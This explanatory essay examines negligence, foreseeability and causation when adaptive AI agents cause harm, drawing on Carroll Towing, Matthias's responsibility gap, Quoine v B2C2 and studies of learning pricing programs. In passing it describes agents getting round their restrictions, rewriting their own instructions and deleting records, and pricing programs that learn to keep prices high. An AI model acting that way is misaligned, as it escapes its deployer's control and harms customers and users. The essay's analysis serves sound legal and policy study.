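# Foreseeability, control and causation when adaptive AI agents cause harm

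## What the law asks before it blames a person for a machine's act

An adaptive agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal and changes how it acts in response to data, feedback or its surroundings. Companies use such agents to answer customers, write and run software, place trades and steer cars. Occasionally an agent does damage that nobody ordered or specifically expected. Whoever is harmed will want compensation, which has to come from a person or an organisation. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, issued a statement of English law on such harms, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to the summary in Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), an AI system has no legal personality in England and Wales and so cannot itself be liable.

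When an agent causes harm, the candidates for blame are usually the developer who trained the model, the deployer who built it into a product or service, and the user who set it to work. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that each has only part of the relevant knowledge. Developers know their models' limits and typical failures but not what people will do with them. Deployers fit the model to the setting where harm occurs, often with less technical skill than the developer. Users understand their own purposes best but may never hear of a weakness that the developer or deployer found.

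Much of the legal argument concerns negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk to someone the defendant owed a duty of care. A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position, with the knowledge then available, would have anticipated it. The main alternative is strict liability, under which the injured person need not prove carelessness. Foreseeability is harder to judge when agents pick their own methods, and since *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), philosophers have argued over whether learning machines cause some harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible.

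### The elements of negligence

A claimant has to show a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. Herbosch (2025) gives this usual list in *Liability for AI Agents*. The causal link involves both a factual question and a legal one. Foreseeability can matter to duty, breach and legal causation, in a somewhat different way each time. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, distinguishes these roles by examining the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's attempt to state as rules what American courts do. Courts can choose whether to follow it.

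Duty is the question of whether the defendant had to take care towards the plaintiff at all. Under the Restatement, people nearly always owe this duty when their active conduct risks physical harm, and a judge may rule otherwise only for a stated reason of principle or policy. Its drafters wanted judges to leave foreseeability out of the decision. In American courts the judge decides duty and the jury decides breach, so a judge who finds no duty because the harm looked unforeseeable has decided a question that belongs to the jury. State courts do not all agree. In Connecticut, the threshold inquiry is whether the defendant could foresee the specific harm that the plaintiff alleges (Steenson, 2023). A developer's argument that nobody could have predicted the harm an agent caused may therefore end the case before trial in one state and go to the jury in another.

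A deployer's duty is less automatic than a developer's. Herbosch derives it from the deployer's relationship to the victim, such as doctor to patient or driver to other road users. He adds that negligence law sometimes restricts recovery for purely economic loss, which will matter more for agents that handle money than for those that drive cars.

Breach is the failure to take reasonable care. Under Section 3 of the Restatement, reprinted in H2O's free casebook *Breach of Duty*, the main factors are the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would reduce it. The defendant need not have foreseen the harm if a reasonable person would have.

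Factual causation compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Under section 26 of the Restatement, quoted in *New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010), conduct is a factual cause of a harm that would not have occurred without it. The American judge Learned Hand applied this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A barge, the *Anna C*, broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had readjusted her lines. A tanker's propeller holed her and she sank. Her attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. Hand reasoned that the attendant's presence would not have prevented the breakaway, because there was no ground for thinking that the tug's men would have listened to him. But he would have found the damage and called for help from two tugs with pumps, which could have kept her afloat. The barge company's failure to keep a man aboard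 was therefore a cause of the sinking but not of the collision, and the company had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. For an AI agent, one way to make the same comparison is to replay the run with the missing safeguard in place.

Many factual causes are too remote from a harm for the law to assign responsibility. Legal causation, which American lawyers call proximate cause, concerns whether the connection is close enough. Section 29 of the Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In Zipursky's standard example, a father hands his child a loaded gun, and she drops it on somebody's foot. Handing over the gun was careless and led to the injury, but the father is not liable in negligence for it. His conduct was careless because the gun might fire, and an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much.

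The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a hospital carelessly gives a scheduling agent permission to delete patient records, and the agent books two patients into one operating theatre at the same time. If granting that permission was the hospital's only carelessness, the double booking falls outside the risk that made it careless, since an agent without the permission could have made the same mistake. A test of foreseeability alone would give a different result in both cases, because it is foreseeable that a child will drop something or that a scheduler will double-book. The Restatement adopts the narrower test partly because foreseeability leaves it uncertain "what must be foreseen, by whom, and at what time".

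A later event or decision, which lawyers call an intervening act, may also break the legal link. In *Carroll Towing* the obvious candidate was the tug crew's poor work on the lines. Hand did not let it excuse the barge company, because hasty work by others was to be expected in a crowded wartime harbour during the short days of January. It is less clear whether an AI agent's own unexpected act could break the link. Reed and colleagues think that the unpredictable conduct of autonomous AI does break the connection between a harm and a particular human. Herbosch finds such claims exaggerated and compares AI cases with medical malpractice, where courts have long dealt with uncertainty about how a treatment affected a patient's recovery. His comparison works well for factual causation but helps less with legal causation, where everyone may know exactly what the agent did and the only difficulty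 is that it was unexpected.

### Why prevention depends on foresight

Blaming someone for a harm they did not intend means holding that they should have acted differently beforehand. In negligence, this means they should have taken a precaution against a particular risk, as people fit smoke alarms against fire and locks against thieves. Someone with no reason to suspect a risk cannot tell which precaution would address it and has no reason to spend money on one. If a court found that person at fault, others in the same position would learn nothing about how to behave. The court therefore has to judge the conduct by what a reasonable person could have known at the time.

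In 1954 the English Court of Appeal heard a claim by two patients who were permanently paralysed after being given an anaesthetic for minor operations. The hospital had kept the anaesthetic in glass ampoules immersed in sterilising fluid, and, according to e-lawresources' *Roe v Minister of Health*, the fluid had got in through cracks too small to see. The court found no breach, because nobody knew at the time that this could happen and the hospital had followed normal procedure. Lord Denning, in *Roe v Minister of Health*, warned that it is easy to be wise after the event; the standard of care depends on the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

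Ignorance of a risk does not always protect a defendant. Zipursky notes that, under the Restatement's commentary, reasonable care sometimes includes trying to find out how likely an injury is.

Under Hand's opinion in *Carroll Towing*, an owner is liable for omitting adequate precautions if their cost (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the size of the resulting loss (L). P varies with the circumstances. Hand observed that the danger from a moored barge rises when a storm threatens or when the harbour is crowded. If a precaution would prevent only some of the accidents, it makes sense to compare its cost with the part of the expected loss that it would avert.

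In an invented example, an agent makes 20,000 runs a month, and each destructive act, such as deleting a customer's database, costs $200,000. A safeguard costing $50,000 a month would stop 80% of these acts.

| Invented figures, per month | Known rate: 1 in 10,000 runs | Believed rate: 1 in 10 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected destructive acts | 2 | 0.002 |
| Expected loss | $400,000 | $400 |
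| Loss the safeguard would avert | $320,000 | $320 |
| Cost of the safeguard | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Is the safeguard due? | Yes | No |

Both columns could describe the same agent. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000 but the deployer sincerely believes it is 1 in 10 million, the deployer will skip a safeguard worth more than six times its cost. A court will then have to decide whether a reasonable deployer would have held that belief.

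The duty to find out matters a good deal here. The safeguard breaks even at a rate of 1 in 64,000, so the deployer needs to know only whether the agent's rate is above or below that. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, a trial of 30,000 runs on dummy data would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one destructive act. About 192,000 clean runs would be enough to rule out a rate worse than break-even at the same level of confidence. Supporting the figure of 1 in 10 million by testing alone would take about 30 million clean runs, or 125 years of ordinary traffic. A deployer who relies on that figure must therefore have got it from somewhere other than experience with the agent, and a claimant's lawyer will ask where. At 1 in 10 million, the chance of at least one destructive act in a given month is 0.2%, so after a first incident it is far more likely that the estimate was wrong than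 that the deployer was unlucky.

All of this assumes that the trial runs resemble the real ones and that the agent on trial is still the agent in use.

### Four kinds of adaptation

"Adaptive" can refer to any of four processes in an agent. These processes differ in how they affect prediction and control, where control means the practical power to set, limit, watch or stop what a system does.

Training before release is the most familiar form of adaptation. A training program adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until its outputs fit the examples or rewards it receives. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and engineers learn what the network does mainly by testing it, a problem Matthias complained about in 2004. This makes the network's behavior harder to predict, but it hardly reduces the developer's control if the weights then stay fixed, because the developer can keep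 testing the finished system for as long as it is willing and can afford to, and can decline to release it.

Planning during a task does not change the model's weights. The user supplies a goal, and the agent works out the steps and revises them as new information comes in. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The agent's steps become hard to predict, and harder still when it can recruit other agents to help. The deployer has less control the more it lets the agent act without approval. A company whose agent can make payments on its own has usually chosen that arrangement, and could have kept human sign-off in the process, though payments would have been somewhat slower.

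When a system keeps learning after release, its developer can foresee and control less of what it does. Its settings change with use, so the developer's tests no longer describe the system in operation. Matthias gives the example of lifts in an office tower that learn to wait on the 34th floor during a conference there and must unlearn this the following week. He argues that the programmer of such a system transfers part of the control to its environment, including many users whose influence nobody can foresee. The developer can still freeze the learning, but the customer would then lose the feature it paid for. Herbosch considers careful performance logs especially important for such agents. Without them, nobody can later establish what state the system was in on the day of an accident.

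Finally, an agent may edit its own instructions or memory. Some agents keep notes in text files that they load at the start of each run, and some have permission to rewrite the file that sets out how they should behave. This mostly weakens control, because written instructions are one of the deployer's main ways to steer the agent, and after a few weeks the instructions in force may no longer be the deployer's. Reed and colleagues use the phrase "runtime behavioural drift" for an agent whose operating profile shifts through accumulated interaction. Self-editing affects prediction less, because a deployer can read the file, compare today's version with last week's, or lock it. In this respect the file is closer to the old rule-based expert systems, whose contents an engineer could inspect and correct at any time, than to a neural network. Reading the file will not show exactly how the model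 will act on it, but a deployer who gave an agent this permission and never opened the file would have a weak case for claiming that the agent's behaviour was a surprise.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, wrote before language-model agents existed, and his cases are lifts, a Mars rover, a cancer-detection program and a robot dog. In one of them a learning lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, he misses a meeting, and the delay costs a lot of money. The maker can reply that the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building, so that the maker could neither predict nor avert what it did that day. The argument behind the cases goes roughly like this:

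1. A person is rightly responsible for something only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual transfers control from maker to operator by specifying what the machine will do. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the maker for one that does not.
3. A machine that learns in operation follows rules that its maker did not write and cannot fully check. If it learns by trial and error, it has to make errors in order to learn.
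4. In a growing number of cases no human can supervise the machine as it runs, because it has better information than the operator or works too fast.
5. For some of the machine's actions, then, neither maker nor operator has enough control to be responsible, and there is nobody else.
6. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler programs cannot do the same jobs.

The result is a responsibility gap, in which a machine does harm and no human meets the usual conditions for responsibility. Matthias thought that traditional concepts could not bridge this gap and that moral practice and legislation would have to find another way to deal with it. The premise that responsibility follows control has a counterpart in current legal thinking. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UK taskforce considers a developer more likely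 to be liable the more its system can do without human input.

Two of Matthias's footnotes bear on how far his argument applies in law. In one, he accepts that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of their dangers, but sets this aside as "a different point", though in negligence it is often the main one. Herbosch places a deployer's possible fault in the decision to start or continue relying on the agent, which the deployer fully controls. In the other footnote, Matthias says that someone may be able to predict that 97% of lifts will run within 1% of their best performance, but that such a figure does not help settle who is responsible because it is no guarantee against errors.

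Hand's formula requires only a rate of error. A deployer who knows that its agent will wreck two databases a month, without knowing which two, knows enough to owe its customers a safeguard. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, but they differ on this point. His argument may well show that nobody is to blame for the particular error, but not that nobody is to blame for running a machine with that error rate and no protection. His argument regains its force when the rate is unknown or keeps changing because the machine is still learning.

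### Four gaps, or too many people to ask

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that Matthias treats several problems as one. He described a culpability gap, as when an automated car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented. They add three others. A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their own decisions to one another; their example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a machine's diagnosis. A public accountability gap arises when officials rely on systems from private suppliers and citizens cannot get an explanation. An active responsibility gap arises when the engineers and managers who build or use AI do not recognise a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or the will to act on it.

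They also deny that learning machines created the problem. Bureaucracies and corporations have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little and for which no one was clearly to blame. An automated car involves a driver, a carmaker, one or more software firms, data from other drivers, a standards body and a regulator, and it would do so even if it never learned anything. Better prediction of what a model will do would therefore not settle, for negligence law, which of these parties should have acted on the prediction.

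Other philosophers doubt that the gap matters much. Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts that nobody is culpable, provided engineers have kept the failure rate as low as technology allows and have not concentrated the risk on a few people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what needs to be proved, that anyone can say what reasonable care for AI is. Their reply has some force, because engineers are still working out which precautions are effective for agents, whereas everyone in Hand's case understood the purpose of keeping a man on the barge. B and the share of the loss that a precaution averts may therefore be as uncertain as P. This makes the standard hard to apply, though that is a smaller problem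 than having no standard.

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that when AI causes harm, too many people are responsible, not too few. He means responsibility as answerability, an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to those it has hurt. He proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault. Kiener borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who has done nothing wrong runs over a child through sheer bad luck. Most people would be appalled if the driver shrugged and told the parents that it had nothing to do with him, and Kiener takes this reaction as evidence that the driver owes them an answer.

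By the same reasoning, more people can be answerable when an automated car crashes. In one of Kiener's scenarios, an engineer, Carol, has designed software that speeds up when the road looks clear and occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip on wet surfaces. Together, their choices cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, as are the testers, interface designers and regulators who contributed and had obligations of their own. Kiener admits that this creates a dilemma, because nobody can in practice hold them all to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

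Critics can object that answerability is a thin substitute for blame and leaves the gap in blame open. Kiener replies that they need to explain what blame would add once a fair practice of answering was in place, and he leaves room for blame when the answers reveal fault. For the law, the more pressing problem is compensation. A person who has lost a business to a runaway agent may receive sincere explanations but no money, since on Kiener's account someone who shows due diligence can still avoid legal redress. His dilemma troubles courts less than it troubles philosophers. In the case of the *Anna C*, Hand divided the sinking damages equally among three parties who had each contributed to the loss. The division was rough, but no party had to bear the whole loss, and none escaped liability because the others were also at fault.

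### Unpredictable in detail and unpredictable in kind

Matthias's argument assumes that if nobody could have predicted a particular act, nobody could have predicted the sort of harm it caused. That is not true in general. Fire insurers, for example, set premiums without knowing which houses will burn. In Matthias's own example, a robot dog experiments with its gait, learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. An engineer might never have thought of the gallop, but most parents would have foreseen that a robot moving around a family flat may knock over a child.

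Herbosch's main reply to those who think negligence law cannot deal with AI is that the law "only requires that a category of harm be foreseeable", and the category usually is. For example, a diagnostic tool will produce wrong diagnoses and a self-driving car will hit things. Reed and colleagues cite the opposite view of Andrew Selbst, a law professor, who holds that no one can foresee many, and perhaps most, AI errors unless the system is explainable. The two positions are closer than they look, because a deployer may be unable to foresee an individual error, as Selbst holds, and still know that errors of that sort will occur.

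A court can also describe the harm too broadly, so that everything is foreseeable because something can always go wrong. In *Roe* (1954), everyone knew that anaesthetics could injure patients, and a court that accepted that description of the harm would have found the hospital liable. But this general knowledge suggested no precaution against seepage through invisible cracks. If foreseeability matters because it makes prevention possible, the description should be just specific enough to point to a precaution that would have helped. How generally a court should state the harm is still open to dispute, and the answer will matter more where, as in California, a defendant may not plead that the AI acted autonomously.

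By that measure, a good deal of the harm agents cause is foreseeable in kind. The deployer of an agent with permission to delete records knows that it could delete them, even though the deployer cannot know what steps might lead to a deletion, or why. That knowledge is enough to suggest keeping a backup, narrowing the permission or requiring a human check before anything irreversible happens. These precautions limit the damage the agent can do, so the deployer can take them without predicting its behavior.

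Herbosch limits his argument to systems that perform specific tasks, as he says present ones do, because such tasks go wrong in recognisable ways. A future system with broader abilities, he writes, might do harm of a kind that nobody could name in advance. General-purpose agents already test that limit. If an agent stays within its permissions, its deployer can still list the possible harms by looking at what the agent can access. But Reed and colleagues include agents getting round their restrictions among the ordinary risks of agentic AI. If an agent does this and harms someone through a system its deployer never meant it to enter, the list is no longer reliable, and the claimant would need other evidence that the harm was foreseeable, most likely from what the same agent, or others like it, had done before.

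## Quoine v B2C2: trades made by a program that could not learn

In April 2017 a trading program on a Singapore exchange sold one cryptocurrency, ether, for another, bitcoin, at about 250 times the market price. The program did not adapt in any of the four ways described above. Its author had written every rule it followed, including the one that produced the price. The lawsuit over these trades shows how courts deal with a surprising result from a predictable program. It was a contract case, so nobody had to prove negligence, but foresight still mattered because the exchange's main defence depended on whether someone on the seller's side had known, or ought to have known, that the buyers were making a mistake.

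### A password change and an empty order book

The facts come from the Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), and the Singapore Court of Appeal's judgment, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran the exchange and was also its main market maker, a trader that constantly offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference in price. It made about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, by its technical chief's estimate, using a program that took prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, was a much smaller market maker there. One of its founders, Maxime Boonen, had written nearly all of its trading software.

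Boonen's software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders already on the exchange. It would have stopped if there were no orders, and he wanted it to run day and night without supervision, so he gave it a fallback price for when the order book, the exchange's list of open orders, was empty or nearly empty. The fallback price for selling was at first close to infinity. He later lowered it to the equivalent of about 50 bitcoin for one ether and then, in June 2016, to 10. He testified that he wanted a price so favourable that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted, but not so extreme that an exchange would reject the order.

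On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to make the matching changes to its own market-making program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Nobody at Quoine noticed, because the alert for this failure was off. Over the next six days the order book emptied. Late on 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the remaining orders that two customers who traded with borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. It began buying ether for them at the best available price to repay their loans. The software used up Quoine's old orders at about 0.04 bitcoin, then other traders' orders at up to 1 bitcoin, and at 11.52 p.m. it reached B2C2's orders at 10 bitcoin.

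B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. The appeal judges counted 13 trades, while the trial judge counted seven. One of the buyers, Pulsar, had only 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange debited more than 3,000 because Quoine had not built in a check on whether a customer could pay. Boonen saw the trades the next morning and at 6.15 sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

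### Whose knowledge counted, and when

Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible. A page of risk warnings on its website said it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but both courts held that the page did not change the contract, because Quoine had not told customers that it contained new terms. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the trades were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake.

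Courts seldom release people from contracts on that ground, because the other side must be able to rely on what they appeared to agree to. Singapore law makes two exceptions. If one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows it, there is no contract. If the other party did not know but should have, a court may set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably. In *Digilandmall* (2005), a seller had accidentally advertised a $3,854 printer online for $66, and 784 people ordered 4,086 of them before anyone corrected the price. The seller did not have to deliver to the buyers who sued, because they had known the price was an error.

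Two programs made the trades on the night of 19 April, and no human knew of them until afterwards. Quoine argued that the traders would never have agreed on such a price if they had met on the floor of an exchange. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, called this comparison artificial, because they had all chosen to trade through computers without human involvement. He looked instead for the person whose knowledge explained what the machine did. He reasoned that for a kitchen blender this is whoever puts in the ingredients and starts it, but for trading software it is the programmer, because the person who switches it on does not decide how it will behave. He therefore examined what Boonen knew when writing the relevant part of the code.

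Four of the five appeal judges agreed, but they extended the period, counting knowledge from the time of programming until the contract is formed. The knowledge of whoever runs the program may count as well as its author's. Otherwise a programmer could write code innocently, discover later that it was about to profit from someone's error, and leave it running. The 6.15 email came too late to count because the contracts already existed by then.

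Commentators had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that has not happened yet. The majority replied that the programmer need only have had the type of mistake in mind, much as a defendant in negligence need only have foreseen the category of harm. But the test it adopted is far harder to meet than the negligence test. Quoine had to show that Boonen knew, or should have known, that an offer at 10 bitcoin "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and that he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

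Boonen had foreseen that the order book might empty, and he would have been aware that someone's error was one possible cause. In negligence, that foresight might be enough to require a precaution. Here it did not help Quoine, because Boonen had not thought error was the only possible cause and his main aim was to keep the software running safely. Thorley found Boonen's programming opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority saw no reason to disagree.

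The majority also thought, unlike Thorley, that the buyers had not been mistaken about a term. The exchange had placed orders for them at the best available price, and they got that price. Their only mistake was assuming that the exchange would work properly. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract, although it won its appeal on a separate claim that it had held B2C2's bitcoin on trust.

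The loss fell on Quoine, the company with the most control over what went wrong. Thorley listed seven errors or omissions by Quoine, including having no price limit on forced sales and no way to stop trading when the order book was empty. Quoine could also have included a right to cancel abnormal trades in its terms, as other exchanges had, and it later did so in September 2017. Boonen admitted that he could have capped the amount of bitcoin B2C2 might receive from a sale. But B2C2 could not see that Quoine's program had failed, and its orders had not caused the forced purchases. None of this was central to the majority's reasoning, under which B2C2 would have been protected even if the exchange had been blameless for the breakdown.

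### Lord Mance's test

The fifth judge, Lord Mance, agreed that the buyers had not been mistaken about a term in the ordinary sense, but he would have set the trades aside in equity. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened could have attributed it to anything but a fundamental error. Boonen was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that the price of ether had not moved unusually elsewhere, and his email showed what he had concluded.

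Lord Mance mainly objected that the majority ignored the state of the market at the time of the trades, which is normally central to a case about mistake. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the market will notice the mistake. He did not think that both sides' use of computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords", was a reason to leave that evidence out. He also did not think Quoine's carelessness was decisive, since the same trades could have followed if a mouse had eaten a cable.

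The majority answered that the traders had agreed to deal through algorithms and had not bargained for a final chance to check the terms. This is a good argument against Quoine, which wrote the exchange's rules. It is less convincing against Pulsar, which did not choose when to buy or at what price. But Lord Mance's test would make trades less certain. A price 250 times the market rate is easy to recognise as an error, but a price three times the market rate on a volatile night might not be, and traders would have to go to court to find out whether the trade stood. Reversing trades can also hurt outsiders. B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, though nobody argued that this prevented Quoine from undoing the trades. Lord Mance chose an equitable remedy partly because a court can refuse it when an innocent third party would suffer.

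### If the program had learned its fallback price

The majority relied heavily on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. (Thorley had said "largely deterministic".) That let the judges work backwards from the price to the programmer's reasons for it. But this reasoning requires that someone chose the output, and the majority did not distinguish that from the program repeating its output. A neural network whose weights no longer change can give the same answer every time although nobody chose that answer. A program that picks a random price between 9 and 11 bitcoin is not deterministic, but its author still knows how it will behave.

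Thorley expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own". He quoted Lord Briggs of the UK Supreme Court, who had written that courts already know how to identify the governing mind of a company and would no doubt manage the same for robots. Thorley declined to go further than his case required. The majority thought existing law was adequate for the trades before it and that any fundamental redesign might be better left to legislators.

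Suppose B2C2's program had learned its fallback price by trial and error on records of past trading, with profit as the reward. It settles on 10 bitcoin, and everything else happens as before. The trades would probably still be contracts, because the majority accepted that people can be bound by automated terms they do not know in advance. But the majority also said that the traders were content to accept what their algorithms did at least within "their programmed parameters", and a program free to name any price might not have such parameters. The buyers' mistake would still be about the exchange rather than a term of the contract, and Quoine would probably lose again for that reason alone.

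The reasoning fails at the inquiry into knowledge. The majority began by asking why the programmer had made the algorithm produce this output. Boonen could explain why he chose 10 rather than 50, but the programmer of the learning version could say only that 10 had earned the most in training.

Applied to a program that learns, the majority's test could miss conduct that the law on mistake is supposed to catch. If the training records included a few exchange breakdowns in which forced buyers paid absurd prices, the program might have learned to profit from other people's mistakes without anyone at B2C2 knowing or intending it. The trades would stand under the majority's test, which would also give B2C2 little reason to find out what its program had learned. In negligence, failing to test may be careless, but the court in *Digilandmall* had observed that parties to a contract do not owe each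 other a duty of care. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge, but that rule will not catch a firm that never suspected anything. Crimes that require intent raise a similar problem.

The longer period adopted on appeal would close part of this gap. If B2C2's staff had watched the program profit from two breakdowns and left it running in the hope of a third, they would have had the relevant knowledge before the next contract. The evidence would then be in trading logs and staff messages, and the programmer's original intentions would matter much less. Lord Mance's test would apply unchanged, since it depends on the trade and the market, not on how the program arrived at its price. In a 2025 law journal article, Cheong and Zou instead propose adapting the rules on unconscionable conduct to algorithmic contracts that go wrong.

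### UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions

The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) attributes an automated system's actions without examining the programmer's state of mind. It is a template from the United Nations commission on trade law and has no force until a country enacts it. It covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Under article 7, the parties to a contract may agree on who the system's actions are attributed to. If they have not agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action, and that person cannot disown it solely because the outcome was unexpected.

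Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens this. The other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. Knowledge therefore still matters, but it is the trading parties' knowledge rather than the programmer's, and Article 8 does not require unconscionable conduct.

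In *Quoine*, the surprising action was the purchase of ether on Pulsar's behalf at 10 bitcoin. Thorley could well understand why a trader like Pulsar would not have expected that, although Quoine's risk warnings mentioned very unfavourable prices. It is harder to say whether B2C2 should have known, because article 8 does not specify when the knowledge must exist. B2C2 knew nothing at midnight, but Boonen had already written his email by 6.15 a.m., when B2C2 might have wanted to rely on the trades. The parties may also agree to exclude article 8, and B2C2 would have argued that the exchange's rule on irreversible orders did so. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* is part of a joint project between the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL to draft terms that businesses can use for such matters while legislation is pending.

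Article 8 can also protect a firm from its own learning agent. Suppose the agent sells stock at a hundredth of its value to a buyer who can see that something is wrong. The firm could not have expected that exact price, but it knew that the agent set its own prices and might set a bad one. If a court describes the action as "a bad price", the firm could have expected it and must honour the sale, but if the court describes it as "a sale at a hundredth of the value", the firm can probably avoid the sale.

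## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

In *Quoine*, the strange price came from a line of code that Boonen had written. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied high prices that nobody had written into the code. They had pairs of simple learning programs compete in a simulated market, each programmed only to maximise its own firm's profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate, but they still settled on prices well above the competitive level. In a real market, customers would have paid those prices even though nobody at either firm had decided to overcharge them.

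### Learning to price by trial and error

The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation it may face and a column for every action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from that action in that situation. After each move the program corrects one cell:

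new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and the discount factor, δ, sets how much next period's profit is worth today. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks at random, since otherwise it might never discover that an unpromising action is profitable. All its choices are random at first, but the share of random choices falls over time to almost none.

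Two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. In each period, both programs chose one of 15 prices at the same moment. The "situation" was the pair of prices from the period before, so each table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. If each firm had simply set its best price for the current period, given the other's, both would have charged about 1.47. A monopolist owning both would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' success on a scale between these two outcomes:

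profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 1,000 runs, the average gain was 85%. With the study's demand formula, each firm earns about 0.22 per period under competition and 0.34 under monopoly, so a gain of 85% means a profit of about 0.32, over 40% more than under competition. The average gain stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of random exploration. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

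Bad learning could also produce high prices, so the researchers checked whether the programs could learn to compete. When they cut δ to 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the gain dropped to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices also came close to competitive pricing. These results fit the economic theory of collusion, in which sellers avoid undercutting one another only if they remember past prices and value future profits.

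### The forced price cut

Economists do not call every high price collusion. A seller who undercuts a rival wins customers at once, so a cartel needs something, usually retaliation, to make undercutting unprofitable. To test for retaliation, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of pricing programs had settled into stable behavior, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and then let both go back to pricing as they had learned.

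Suppose both programs were charging 1.78. Under the study's demand formula, a program that cut its price to about 1.60 would earn roughly a tenth more profit that period. In the next period the other program typically retaliated by dropping its own price to about 1.54, although nobody had programmed it to do so. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program that had cut its price earned less overall than if it had not.

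The programs learned very slowly. With one set of middling settings, a pair needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years at one price every five minutes. A firm could instead train its program in a simulation, where the same process takes seconds, but the training does not transfer well. When trained programs faced new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time.

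### High prices without a cartel

Research published in 2025 and 2026 has confirmed the high prices but cast doubt on the retaliation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market, switched the learning off, and reproduced the response to a forced price cut. Then they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which a cartel partner should welcome. In 960 pairs, the other program cut its price, much as it had after an undercut.

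Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable way to depart from the settled prices, which can involve more than a single cut. It would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. This evidence suggests that prices stayed high because neither program had found the profitable way to undercut the other. Calvano and colleagues had calculated that neither program could have improved on its choices in about half of their main runs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute that figure, but at least one program could have done better in all but one of their own pairs. They trained these pairs for a fixed time instead of waiting for stable behaviour, which may explain some of the difference.

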